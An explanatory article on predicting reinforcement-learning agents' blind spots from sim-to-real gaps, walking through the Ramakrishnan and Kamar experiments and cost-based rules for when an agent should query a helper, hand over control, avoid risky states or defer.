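# Acting on Predicted Blind Spots: When Agents Should Ask for Help, Hand Over Control or Avoid Risky States

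## What a blind-spot predictor tells an agent

Engineers often train robots and self-driving cars in simulation, where practice is cheap and a crash harms nobody. No simulator matches the real world completely, and some of the differences matter. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator that lets a car learn to steer, turn and stop but contains no emergency vehicles. When that car meets an ambulance on a real road, its software registers a large white vehicle, and the car drives on when it should pull over. It does this with full confidence because driving on past a large white vehicle was always right in training. The paper, from MIT and Microsoft Research, opened a line of work on predicting where such errors will happen, so that a machine can get help, give up control or avoid the situation.

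Driverless cars still fail around ambulances. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers that it had documented multiple cases of cars blocking ambulances and firefighters or failing to recognise flashing lights. It added that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". The letter does not discuss causes. Modern cars have cameras that pick up flashing lights, so a missing feature is only one possible explanation.

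### States, observations and blind spots

Reinforcement learning, the method in the 2018 paper, trains a decision-making program (the agent) by trial and error. A state is the full situation on the road, including the ambulance and its siren. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent through its sensors and the features its software uses to describe the world. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that is high for good driving, and training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for each observation. In the simulator, state and observation are the same, so "large white vehicle ahead" describes the situation completely, and a policy that keeps driving receives full reward. On the road, a delivery van and an ambulance are different states that produce the same observation.

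This is aliasing, where several real states look identical to the agent because it lacks the feature that separates them. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) already treated it as a standard obstacle in *Reinforcement Learning*, under the names "perceptual aliasing" and "hidden state". Aliasing alone does not always cause a mistake. In a puzzle from *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), an agent ends up in one of two dark rooms, one with a treasure and one with a tiger, and observes the same thing in both. The agent stays locked in the room whatever it does, so no action there is worse than another.

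Trouble starts when look-alike states call for different actions. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, the longer journal version of the work, turn this into a definition. Write π(o) for the action that the policy picks on observation o, and let A(s, a) equal 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is not. Then:

*o is a blind spot if A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that maps to o.*

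A state as the agent sees it counts as a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in even one of the real states that look the same to it, however rare that state is. Which states count also depends on how strict the judge is. In some of the experiments, only the best action was acceptable. In others, a more lenient simulated judge accepted any action whose shortfall from the best one was below a cut-off, set at the 95th percentile of all possible shortfalls in one game and the 70th in another. The same agent in the same world therefore has fewer blind spots under the lenient judge.

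A blind-spot predictor is a learned model made up of a classifier, which returns the probability that an observation is a blind spot, and a threshold, which turns that probability into a yes or no. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, compares the output to a heat map over all the situations the agent met in training.

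If the predictor returns 0.9 for "large white vehicle ahead", there is a 90% chance that at least one real state behind this observation, such as an ambulance, makes driving on unacceptable. The figure does not estimate what share of such vehicles are ambulances. An observation can be a near-certain blind spot even when the agent's action is right 999 times in 1,000, and an agent that asks every time will then ask unnecessarily 999 times. The predictor also doesn't identify the right action or estimate how much harm the wrong one would do.

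The predictor learns from labels supplied by a helper, which is either a human or another system with better sensors. The 2018 and 2020 papers treat the helper as an oracle that sees the true state and answers correctly. The helper can drive while the agent compares its own intended actions with the helper's (a demonstration), or it can watch the agent drive and step in when something goes wrong (a correction). A correction shows directly that an action was unacceptable, while a demonstration shows only that the agent and helper differ, and two different actions may both be fine. Aliasing makes the labels contradict each other. For example, a car might pass a white van nine times without correction, then be corrected for passing an ambulance that looks the same to it. That one correction shows that the observation is unsafe, whereas no number of acceptable passes would prove it safe. As Matheson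 points out, a simple majority vote would wrongly label it safe.

### Why the agent's own confidence misleads

An agent that asks for help whenever its own confidence is low can avoid many errors, but not those it makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls these high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence errors "known unknowns". In the paper's example, an image classifier is trained on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence, because colour alone was enough to separate the two animals in training.

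The white dog is the milder case because its ears and muzzle are in the picture, and more varied training pictures would teach the classifier to use them. The ambulance's lights are not in the car's observation at all. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhao et al., 2020) concludes that when features are insufficient, as here, finding confident errors is intractable unless an oracle supplies exact labels. The paper regards such an oracle as unrealistic in general, and so assumes that confident predictions are safe. Blind-spot prediction drops that assumption and relies on the oracle, so much of its practical value depends on how good real helpers are.

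More elaborate measures of uncertainty have the same problem. A common method is to train several models separately, as an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from too little data or too weak a model. But models trained in the same simulator all learn the same response to large white vehicles, so they agree and are all wrong. Novelty detection, which flags inputs unlike anything in training, also fails because the observation is familiar. Ramakrishnan and colleagues make both points, and later work on uncertainty supports the one about ensembles well beyond driving.

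Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of neural networks on artificial data with a stretch where the true curve was hard to learn and the noise was close to zero. The networks systematically missed the curve there. The method counted their error as noise in the data, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low where the prediction was wrong. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the error that all members of an ensemble share "invisible" to their disagreement. In the language models they measured, this invisible error shrinks faster with model size than the visible error, so disagreement among larger models reveals a larger share of the total error. But that trend concerns models with too little capacity, and extra capacity does not supply a feature that is missing from the input.

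*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts a robot's motion. Even with independently trained members, the ensemble was overconfident by a factor of 5.2 at 100 steps ahead. Its error bars contained the true value 15% of the time, compared with 68% for well-calibrated error bars.

If the agent trains on real roads with ambulances, the missing feature does leave a trace in the data, but it looks like chance. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) groups unobserved features with noise, as uncertainty that more data on the same features cannot remove. The agent might learn that one large white vehicle in a hundred is an ambulance. That estimate can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match how often the event occurs, and still not help the agent tell whether the vehicle in front is an ambulance.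 Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the extreme example of a language model that is fully calibrated even though it ignores the text and always predicts the overall frequency of each word. The advantage of a blind-spot predictor over a confidence score therefore comes mainly from its data, because its labels come from somebody who saw the ambulance.

### Why retraining cannot settle it

Ramakrishnan and colleagues advise against simply retraining the policy on those labels. A policy has to treat all vehicles that look large and white to the agent alike. Let p be the share of these vehicles that are ambulances, c the loss from failing to pull over for an ambulance, and d the loss from pulling over unnecessarily. The policy's average loss is then pc if it drives on and (1 − p)d if it pulls over.

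Suppose a vehicle that looks like a white van to the car has probability p = 0.01 of being an ambulance, and pulling over unnecessarily has a loss of d = 1. If driving past an ambulance has a loss of c = 50, the expected loss is 0.5 for driving on and 0.99 for pulling over, so the retrained car still drives past every ambulance. If c = 500, the expected loss of driving on rises to 5, and the car stops for every white van. Retraining makes the car choose the mistake with the lower expected loss. More data would improve the estimate of p but wouldn't prevent the mistake. A helper who can see the lights would prevent it, though asking for help also has a loss.

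Choosing at random does not help the car either, since the expected loss would lie between those of the two actions. Randomizing can help an agent that gets another try at every step, but the car passes the ambulance only once. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent going from an office to a printer. On the way, it may be in either of two places that look like "hall" and require opposite moves. With any fixed rule, it takes an infinite number of steps on average, but if it goes east with probability of about 0.6 and west with about 0.4, it eventually reaches the printer.

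Memory is a better remedy where it applies. An agent that records recent observations may be able to tell the ambulance from the van if the traffic ahead pulled over a few seconds ago. Kaelbling and colleagues consider memory the only truly effective answer across a wide range of environments, but it helps only if the agent could have observed something different in the lead-up to each of the two states. Engineers can also add the missing sensor or feature once they know which one it is, and they can use a map of likely blind spots to decide where to look.

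### What prediction rests on

The predictor uses the same limited features as the agent, so it cannot detect ambulances any better, but it can learn that errors cluster in some part of what the agent observes. The whole approach depends on blind spots correlating with features the agent has, rather than occurring at random. If emergency vehicles correlate with size or colour, for instance, a few corrections are enough for the predictor to flag large white vehicles in general as possible blind spots, including many that no helper ever labelled.

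Catcher, one of the two test games in the 2018 and 2020 papers, illustrates this assumption. The agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the version that stands in for the real world, some fruit is bad and the agent should move away from it, but the agent has no feature for the type of fruit. It does observe where the fruit is, and bad fruit falls only in the right half of the screen, so the predictor can learn to flag that half as a likely blind spot. Agents that used the predictor to decide when to ask scored higher than agents that never asked, but the experimenters had built the correlation into the game. The result shows that a predictor can exploit such a correlation, but not how often one exists on real roads.

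The method is of little use unless features the agent can see help distinguish its blind spots from other situations. If ambulances had the same mix of sizes and colours as other traffic, the predictor would return the same probability for every vehicle, and the agent could only ask for help always or never. A low probability is also weak reassurance, because it may only mean that no helper has yet labelled anything similar.

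### Who acts next

When the probability passes the threshold, the agent can respond in five ways, which differ in who acts next and in what they need in order to work.

| Response | Who acts next | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an action | The agent, carrying out one action that the helper chose | A helper who perceives the missing feature and answers before the action is due |
| Ask a question | The agent, choosing for itself with one more piece of information | A question that gets at the missing feature, and a policy that can use the answer |
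| Hand over control | The helper, for one or more steps | Working controls, time to grasp the situation, a rule for giving control back |
| Accept closer supervision | The agent, while the helper watches | The helper's attention for the whole stretch, and a way to step in |
| Avoid the state | The agent, on a different course | Early warning, a model of where actions lead, and a safer alternative |

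Asking for an action and asking a question are both queries, because the agent gets one thing from the helper and then carries on. The difference matters because a car can ask "what should I do?" without any concept of an ambulance, but it can ask "is that an ambulance?" only if its software already has a way to represent the answer.

Commercial self-driving services mostly keep control in the vehicle. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says its remote staff answer specific requests for information from the car's own system. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, allows its remote specialists to give only information and advice, and the truck acts on a suggestion if and when it can find a way to do so. Markey (2026), a US senator who questioned seven companies, found that remote operators generally give guidance or approvals rather than drive, and that the companies refused to disclose how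 often the operators intervene. Waymo also says its remote staff do not continuously monitor the cars. If a Waymo car's software fails to flag a blind spot, the car sends no request, and no remote assistant is watching for the error.

Time is the other constraint. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident that exposed the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention. If an agent asks for help only when an ambulance is already alongside, it may be too late for anyone to help. A handover takes even longer because the person has to understand the scene before steering through it.

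Avoidance needs no helper at that moment. It is also the oldest of the five. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) traces it to a 1991 algorithm by Whitehead and Ballard that identified aliased states and then avoided them. Avoidance requires the most from the predictor, which must estimate the blind-spot probability of observations several steps ahead, while the agent can still change course.

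## Asking for an action in flagged states

Asking for an action is simple to implement because the agent needs only a blind-spot probability, a threshold and somebody to ask. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this response in 2018 and again in 2020 on agents that played two simple video games and could ask an oracle for an action.

### The loop, step by step

At every time step the agent goes through the same routine:

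1. The world is in a real state s, and the agent receives only the observation o.
2. The predictor's classifier returns C(o), the probability that o is a blind spot.
3. The agent compares C(o) with the threshold t.
4. If C(o) is above t, the agent asks the oracle, which sees s, for the best action and carries it out. Otherwise it carries out π(o), the action its policy learned in simulation.
5. The world moves to a new state, and the routine starts again.

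Each answer from the oracle covers one step, so an agent needs 20 answers to get through a dangerous stretch of 20 steps. If the predictor fails to flag one of those steps, the agent follows its own policy there and may undo what the oracle has just done. The oracle also picks the action that is best if equally good actions follow it, so a single answer can lead the agent into a position that the oracle would have handled well but the agent handles badly.

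The agent does not learn from the answer, because its policy and predictor stay fixed during the test. If the same observation comes up again, it asks again.

### From contradictory labels to a probability

The predictor first has to turn contradictory labels into C(o). Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating how often different observers make errors. Its initial guess for each observation is the share of that observation's labels that are "unacceptable". From these guesses, it estimates how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe observations receive each kind of label. It then uses those rates to revise the guesses, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stabilize.

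With corrections, the team could fix one of the rates in advance, because a safe observation never receives an "unacceptable" label. Suppose that 20% of observations are blind spots and that the helper objects to the agent's action on one visit in ten to a blind spot. Ten visits without an objection then lower the probability only to

0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.08.

With demonstrations, the team could not fix any rate in advance, because safe observations also get some "unacceptable" labels as a result of harmless differences. The algorithm therefore has to estimate every rate from the data.

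A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then extends the results to unlabelled observations. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier that labelled everything safe would usually be right, so the team repeated the blind-spot examples until the two classes balanced. They then set the threshold on held-out data so that the share of flagged observations matched the estimated share of blind spots.

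### Two games with a hidden feature

In Catcher, the agent observes only the horizontal position of its paddle and the horizontal and vertical positions of the falling fruit. In the simulated version, the reward grows as the paddle gets closer to the fruit. In the "real" version, the reward for bad fruit grows with distance instead, and the agent loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath. An agent that has learned to move under every fruit therefore moves to the position with the lowest reward when the fruit is bad.

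In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe, either moving up or letting gravity pull the bird down. It observes the heights of the bird and both pipes, the bird's speed and the distance to the pipes, but not what the pipes are made of. In simulation it gains 10 points for each gap it passes, loses 10 for a crash and gains 0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height, so it learns to fly high and swoop down into low gaps. In the "real" version the pipes are steel or copper. Flying high is still right for steel pipes, but a copper pipe near the ground can cause heavy wind. Near such a pipe, the agent gains 0.1 for flying low and loses 100 for flying high.

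In both games, the oracle was a second software agent that could observe the missing feature. The team trained this agent and used what it had learned to answer queries and to judge the first agent's actions.

### What the agents earned

The team compared each agent that used a predictor with one that never asked and one that asked at every step. They trained the predictors on corrections and on two kinds of demonstrations. In unreviewed demonstrations, every difference between the oracle's action and the agent's intended action counts as "unacceptable". In reviewed demonstrations, the agent checks each difference with the oracle, and the label changes to "acceptable" if the agent's own action would have been acceptable.

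The table gives the Flappy Bird results for a strict oracle that accepts only the best action and a lenient one that also accepts lesser mistakes. "Gap closed" is the agent's gain over never asking, divided by the gain from always asking.

| Agent | Reward (strict) | Query rate | Gap closed | Reward (lenient) | Query rate | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 100% | 12.66 | 100% | 100% |
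| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | 0% | −316.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | 52% | −125.44 | 14% | 58% |
| Unreviewed demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | 36% | −186.46 | 23% | 39% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | 51% | −373.46 | 5% | −17% |

With the lenient oracle, the corrections agent asked at 14% of steps and gained 190.73 of a possible 328.83 points, or 58%. That is a good result for so few queries, but neither reference agent shows how many points the same number of queries at random moments would have gained.

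A reward of −125 is also still poor, since the agent that always asks earns about 13. If the rest of the play is comparable, −316 corresponds to about 3.3 penalties for flying high at a copper pipe and −125 to about 1.4, so asking removed more than half of these serious errors.

The last result is odd because the agent had access to an oracle and was trained on labels that the same oracle had checked, yet it did worse than an agent that never asked.

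### How the training data shape later behaviour

A demonstration covers only the states the oracle visits. In Catcher, the oracle sees that a fruit is bad and moves away, so the recorded observations are all away from bad fruit. The agent's own policy moves directly under the bad fruit, so it makes its mistakes in states that the demonstrations don't label.

Unreviewed demonstrations happen to make up for this. Whenever the oracle moves away from a bad fruit and the agent would have moved closer, the observation gets an "unacceptable" label, even if the fruit is so far away that one step closer does no harm. The predictor learns to flag these distant positions, so the agent asks early, the oracle steers it away, and it never reaches the region without labels.

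This predictor classifies blind spots poorly. In Catcher with the lenient oracle, its F1 score was 0.21 on observations from the training data and 0.27 on others. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the predictor finds most blind spots and raises few false alarms.) The agent using it still earned more reward in play than the corrections agent, but it also asked more often.

Review removes those useful false alarms. The lenient oracle confirms that moving closer to the bad fruit is acceptable at a distance, so the label changes to safe. The agent then approaches the fruit without asking, reaches states that no demonstration covered, and doesn't ask there either. The F1 score fell to 0.08 on familiar observations and 0.15 on others. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the same explanation for Flappy Bird, where review marked the opening moments as safe and the bird then flew high.

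Something similar could happen on a road. A human driver hears a siren two streets away and slows down, while the car would have kept its speed. The driver later agrees that keeping speed would have been fine at that distance. The car then has no reason to ask while the siren is still far away, and no demonstration shows what to do when an ambulance is right behind a car that hasn't slowed down.

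This explains why the reviewed agent did no better than one that never asks, but not why it scored 57 points lower, which the team leave open. Isolated answers may have hurt the agent, because its own policy took over again right after each one. Chance may also have contributed. A strict oracle counts every difference as unacceptable, so review shouldn't change the labels, yet the two demonstration agents' scores differed by 47 points in Flappy Bird. The algorithm makes different assumptions about the two data sets, which could account for some of that gap. The table gives no margins of error, so a difference of 50 points may not be reliable.

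Corrections follow the agent's own path, at least until the oracle steps in. The predictor trained on them reached F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.52 in Catcher with the lenient oracle. *WALL-SS* (2026), a paper on learned models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change, gives the same reason for collecting human corrections: they occur in situations that an imperfect policy actually reaches, which expert demonstrations may not cover.

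But corrections leave the dangerous states unlabeled, because the oracle turns the agent away before it reaches them. In Catcher, this hurt the agent when a game began with the paddle already close to a blind spot, since the agent had no labels for that region to indicate that it should leave.

In a further test, the oracle judged the agent's action in randomly chosen states. The F1 score on familiar observations was then 0.83 with the lenient oracle and above 0.99 with the strict one, so the classifier could learn the blind spots well enough if the labels covered them. But the team acknowledge that people don't naturally give feedback on randomly chosen moments. On a real road, somebody would also have to create the dangerous situations first.

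### Carrying "unacceptable" labels forward

In 2020 Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a fix for the gap in corrections. The agent collects corrections as before, with the oracle steering it away from danger. The system uses the recorded steps to estimate a transition model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. For each observation labeled "unacceptable", it predicts where the agent would have gone if the oracle had not stepped in, and gives the next few predicted observations the same label. The researchers also suggest letting the label fade over a longer sequence.

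One experiment in Catcher measured how much the missing labels mattered by letting the agent run into danger uncorrected and labelling everything it did there. This would not be safe with a real car. The predictor trained on those labels worked much better than the one trained on ordinary corrections. Forward propagation brought the agent to a similar level without the dangerous runs, and in Flappy Bird it moved the reward closer to that of always asking.

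The repair can also label safe observations "unacceptable", because an objection to one action doesn't prove that everything further along the same path is dangerous. An agent with too many flags asks too often. The team consider a few such errors acceptable because they make the agent slightly more cautious. That judgement is easier to accept in an experiment that doesn't penalise queries.

The transition model adds to the risk because its data come from runs in which the oracle kept the agent out of danger, so it has to extrapolate in exactly the region where the new labels go. Extrapolating is easy in Catcher, where fruit falls straight down at constant speed. It would be harder for a robot with cameras, which the team expect would need a simplified description of its surroundings. If real data are scarce, they suggest using the simulator's own dynamics.

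They found that adding only a limited number of corrections to an existing set of demonstrations raised the agent's reward in both games.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, spread the warning in the opposite direction, back to the moments before an error. Their method learns a score that is high where the agent's action differs from an expert's and low where the two agree. An update rule then pulls each step's score towards the next step's, so the agent can ask sooner. In a driving simulator, agents trained with this rule completed 82% of test drives, compared with 57% without it.

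Unlike in the two games, the expert in this setting helps only during training. The policy learns from the expert's answers, and the agent then drives alone in the test. Like any retraining, this works only if the agent can observe what it needs.

### The loop in current robots

Recent robot systems predict failures while they run. The monitor in *ReAP* (2026) predicts what will follow from the robot's next action and estimates the risk. In four simulated settings, it had the best balance between catching failures, warning early and avoiding false alarms. *FARM* (2026), which covers a similar system, describes an earlier monitor that learns its transition model and failure classifier together while the robot is still learning from a human. This is close to the 2020 repair, except that the prediction happens during operation instead of when the training data is prepared.

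*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole loop to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A small added network reads the model's internal activations at each step and returns a failure score. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot pauses, an outside model or a fixed routine nudges the gripper, and the robot resumes. In one demonstration, the nudge let the gripper grasp a mushroom it would have missed. The team didn't measure how often such nudges succeed.

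The team measured which labels give the earliest warning. An AI model marked the moment when each failed attempt went wrong, based on video. On the team's main simulated benchmark, the network gave earlier warnings when it learned only from the steps before that moment than when it also learned from the steps after it. At false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, the network caught an average of 39% of failures in time on types of task that were absent from training. The strongest learned rival, which was trained to treat every step of a failed attempt as a failure, caught 30%. The two did equally well on new tasks of a familiar type.

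This differs from the 2020 result, where labels from inside the danger zone helped because the agent could still act on a warning there. A paddle that starts close to a bad fruit can move away, but a warning comes too late once a gripper has missed the mushroom and hit the table.

### What a simulated oracle leaves out

The oracle in the two games was always right. The closest the team came to a fallible helper was a demonstrator who chose acceptable actions instead of the best ones. Matheson reported that trials with real cars and robots were still to come. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected human feedback to provide fewer samples and introduce new kinds of error. For example, people react slowly, so a correction may come late, and the agent then has to work out which of its recent actions was wrong.

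The oracle also answered instantly. *Learning to Trust* (2025) treats asking as a separate action with a penalty. In one of its test problems, everything pauses while the agent asks. In another, the agent stands still while the target it is chasing keeps moving, as other vehicles would in traffic.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 participants each supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking images of objects the robot had detected. With a learned alert policy, the robot sent about 11 alerts in ten minutes. On average it took 11 seconds from an alert until the robot was making progress again, and 63% of alerts led to an intervention followed by progress. Even so, the robot explored 678 square metres with these alerts, compared with 569 without any, and participants rated their workload lower.

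At the 14% query rate from the games, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would send 84 queries a minute, while the participants dealt with about one a minute.

Finally, queries carry no penalty in the two games, which favours agents that ask too much. In Catcher, an agent whose training was cut short disagreed with the demonstrator more often, so its predictor flagged more observations. This agent asked at 51% of steps and earned 54 points, while the fully trained agent asked at 29% and earned 45. Part of the difference may come from the game itself, which penalises a half-trained agent less.

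A large enough penalty for queries would change the ranking in the Flappy Bird table. Suppose that asking at every step of a game subtracts Q points in total. With the lenient oracle, the agent that always asks then scores 12.66 − Q, and the corrections agent scores −125.44 − 0.14Q. The corrections agent outscores the agent that always asks only when Q exceeds about 161, and it outscores the agent that never asks until Q reaches about 1,360. The experiments had no penalty, so asking at every step was the best policy in the table.

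## Choosing when a prediction justifies asking

Once a query has a price, the agent needs a rule for when a predicted risk is high enough to justify paying it.

### A rule for a single decision

Suppose the agent faces one decision with no later consequences. Let p be the chance that its own action is unacceptable in the present state, and h the chance that the helper's answer is unacceptable there. L is the loss from an unacceptable action, and k is the price of a query in the same units. Acting alone has an expected cost of pL. Asking has an expected cost of k + hL, because the agent pays the price and still bears the helper's mistakes. Asking is therefore better when

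(p − h)L > k, or equivalently p > h + k/L.

The right-hand side of the second form is the threshold for asking. With a loss of 100 for an error, a penalty of 2 for asking and a helper who errs 1% of the time, the threshold is 0.01 + 2/100 = 0.03. If the loss rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.01 + 2/1,000 = 0.012. An agent whose current risk of error is 2% should act alone in the first case, where its expected loss is 2 if it acts alone and 3 if it asks. It should ask in the second case, where its expected loss is 20 if it acts alone and 12 if it asks.

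The threshold for asking never falls below the helper's error rate, however large the loss becomes. If the helper errs more often than the agent in some situation, asking makes things worse even when it imposes no burden. The rule treats the burden of asking as a known number, but in practice it depends on who answers and how often the agent interrupts them.

Estimating such small risks takes a lot of data. If the true risk is 2%, an agent needs about 800 labelled visits to the same observation to get a standard error of half a percentage point. But a wrong decision about whether to ask does little harm when the true risk is close to the threshold. An agent that asks at a risk of 2% when the threshold is 3% incurs an average penalty of 3 instead of 2.

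### The chance of a blind spot is not the chance of an error

In the rule, p is the chance that the agent's action is wrong this time, which can be much lower than the number a blind-spot predictor returns. Suppose that one in 50 vehicles that look to the car like a large white van is an ambulance. A perfect predictor returns 1 whenever the car sees such a vehicle, because some of them are ambulances, but the chance that driving on is wrong is 2%.

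If the car uses 1 instead of 0.02 in the rule, it will ask about every white van at either level of loss. With a loss of 100, the total loss over 50 vans is 150, compared with 100 for never asking. With a loss of 1,000, asking about every van happens to be right, and the total loss is 600 instead of 1,000.

The present risk of an observation o is the sum, over all real states s that look like o, of

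P(s | o) × A(s, π(o)),

where P(s | o) is how likely each state is given the observation, and A is 1 if the agent's action is unacceptable there. The predictor estimates whether this sum is above zero, while the asking rule needs to know how large it is.

Multiplying the blind-spot probability by the average error rate within blind spots roughly converts it into an estimate of the present risk. For example, a blind-spot probability of 0.9 and an error rate of one in ten give a present risk of 0.09. When the labels come from corrections, the Dawid–Skene algorithm estimates the average error rate as the rate at which blind spots receive "unacceptable" labels. However, this method applies the same average error rate to every blind spot, whether the agent errs there on one visit in two or one in a thousand.

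There is still a case for the stricter definition. The risk depends on the local mix of traffic, and near a hospital one white van in five might be an ambulance. The observation is a blind spot whether or not a hospital is nearby. If the loss is very large and nobody knows the mix, asking at every blind spot may be a sensible precaution, but it wastes queries where the mix is known.

### Setting the threshold by frequency

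Ramakrishnan and colleagues set their threshold so that the share of flagged observations matches the estimated share of blind spots. This calculation doesn't include the loss from an error or the burden of asking for help, so an agent that loses 1,000 per error gets the same threshold as one that loses 100.

The team acknowledge that their classifiers gave equal weight to making a mistake and to asking unnecessarily. They suggest a different threshold where errors are more serious, and leave the full trade-off to future work. In the example with a loss of 100, an unnecessary query adds a loss of 3, from the query itself and the helper's expected errors. Failing to ask when the agent is about to err adds 97 more than asking would have, about 32 times the loss from an unnecessary query.

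A designer could not use 0.03 directly as the threshold in the 2020 system, because balancing the two classes in training inflated the scores and left them uncalibrated. If the true share of blind spots is 5%, a score of 0.5 from an otherwise accurate classifier corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. Moving the threshold compensates for this in the yes-or-no output but leaves the scores uncalibrated. To take costs into account, a designer has to either rescale the scores using labelled data or try several thresholds on labelled runs and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

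### A better classifier that earned less

An experiment in Catcher, the falling-fruit game, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Earlier, the demonstrator had always chosen the best action, and the agent had learned the best policy for the simulator. The team then relaxed each assumption. The suboptimal demonstrator picked at random among acceptable actions, and the suboptimal agent was trained for less time. The table gives the results with 50,000 labels. "Label accuracy" is how often the Dawid–Skene algorithm correctly classified observations as safe or as blind spots.

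| Demonstrator | Agent's policy | Label accuracy | F1, familiar observations | F1, others | Reward | Query rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Suboptimal | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Suboptimal | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Suboptimal | Suboptimal | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

With the suboptimal demonstrator and the fully trained agent, the classifier's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rose from 0.6 to 0.96, but the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen blind spot above a randomly chosen safe observation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering.

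The ordering improved because the labels became more uniform. An optimal demonstrator always agrees with the agent in the left half of the screen, where all fruit is good. In the right half the two often disagree, even where the agent's action is acceptable. The algorithm therefore separated observations where they never disagree from those where they sometimes do, and misclassified many safe observations as blind spots. A demonstrator who varies among acceptable actions sometimes disagrees with the agent in every part of the screen, but much more often at blind spots, so the algorithm could tell blind spots from safe observations.

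The reward fell because the algorithm also underestimated how common blind spots were. Frequency matching turned the low estimate into a high threshold, so the agent asked about half as often as before. More labels made the problem worse because they increased the algorithm's confidence in its low estimate. AUC cannot reveal this problem because it does not depend on the threshold.

When the team supplied the true frequency, the agent with suboptimal demonstrations earned much more than the one with optimal demonstrations. An agent wouldn't know that frequency in practice, so the team also tested one that used 33% of its labels on optimal demonstrations to estimate the frequency, and the rest on suboptimal ones to learn where the blind spots were. This worked much better than suboptimal demonstrations alone. But it worked by replacing an estimate that was too low with one that leans towards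 caution, because optimal demonstrations make many safe observations look like blind spots. In another task, the estimates might err in less helpful directions.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues write in their abstract that relaxing both assumptions improved their models' performance, and later in the paper that relaxing both worked better than relaxing either one alone. Label accuracy supports this, since 0.944 is the highest value in its column, but reward does not. The agent with both assumptions relaxed earned 17.7, compared with 44.9 for the original pair and 53.9 when only the agent's policy was suboptimal. Its F1 scores were better than the original pair's but lower than those with only a suboptimal demonstrator.

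The claim could still hold if queries carry a penalty, because the agent with both assumptions relaxed asked at only 9% of steps. Let Q again be the total penalty for asking at every step. The half-trained agent with optimal demonstrations does best of the four when Q is below about 40. The original pair does best when Q is between about 40 and 137, and the agent with both assumptions relaxed does best above that.

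### From the reject option to learning to defer

The one-step rule long predates blind-spot prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty λ, while a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The classifier should decline whenever its most likely class has a probability below 1 − λ. This is the one-step rule with a helper who never errs and λ equal to k/L. If the loss L from an error is 100 and the penalty k for asking is 2, the classifier answers only when it is at least 98% sure.

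Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same cost, whoever deals with it next. Madras and colleagues changed this in 2018 with learning to defer, which takes the helper's performance into account. The system has a predictor f and a deferral rule r, where r(x) is 1 if the system passes input x to the helper and 0 if it answers itself. Training minimises the average of

(1 − r(x)) × [loss of f(x)] + r(x) × [loss of the helper's answer + price].

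The best deferral rule hands a case to the helper when the predictor's expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. A system trained to follow this rule keeps a difficult case if the helper would do no better. Training the predictor and the deferral rule together also lets the predictor specialise in the cases it keeps, because its mistakes on the others add nothing to the total loss.

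Deciding whether a prediction justifies asking for help requires data on the helper as well as the agent. Blind-spot labels mark where the agent's action is unacceptable, but in the 2018 and 2020 experiments they contain no information about the helper's mistakes because the oracle made none.

The expression is also hard to minimise directly, because it jumps when the system switches from answering to deferring, and standard training methods need a smooth function. Designers therefore minimise a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common substitutes based on confidence can produce the wrong deferral rule even with unlimited data. They found a substitute without this flaw by treating "defer" as one more class that the classifier can choose.

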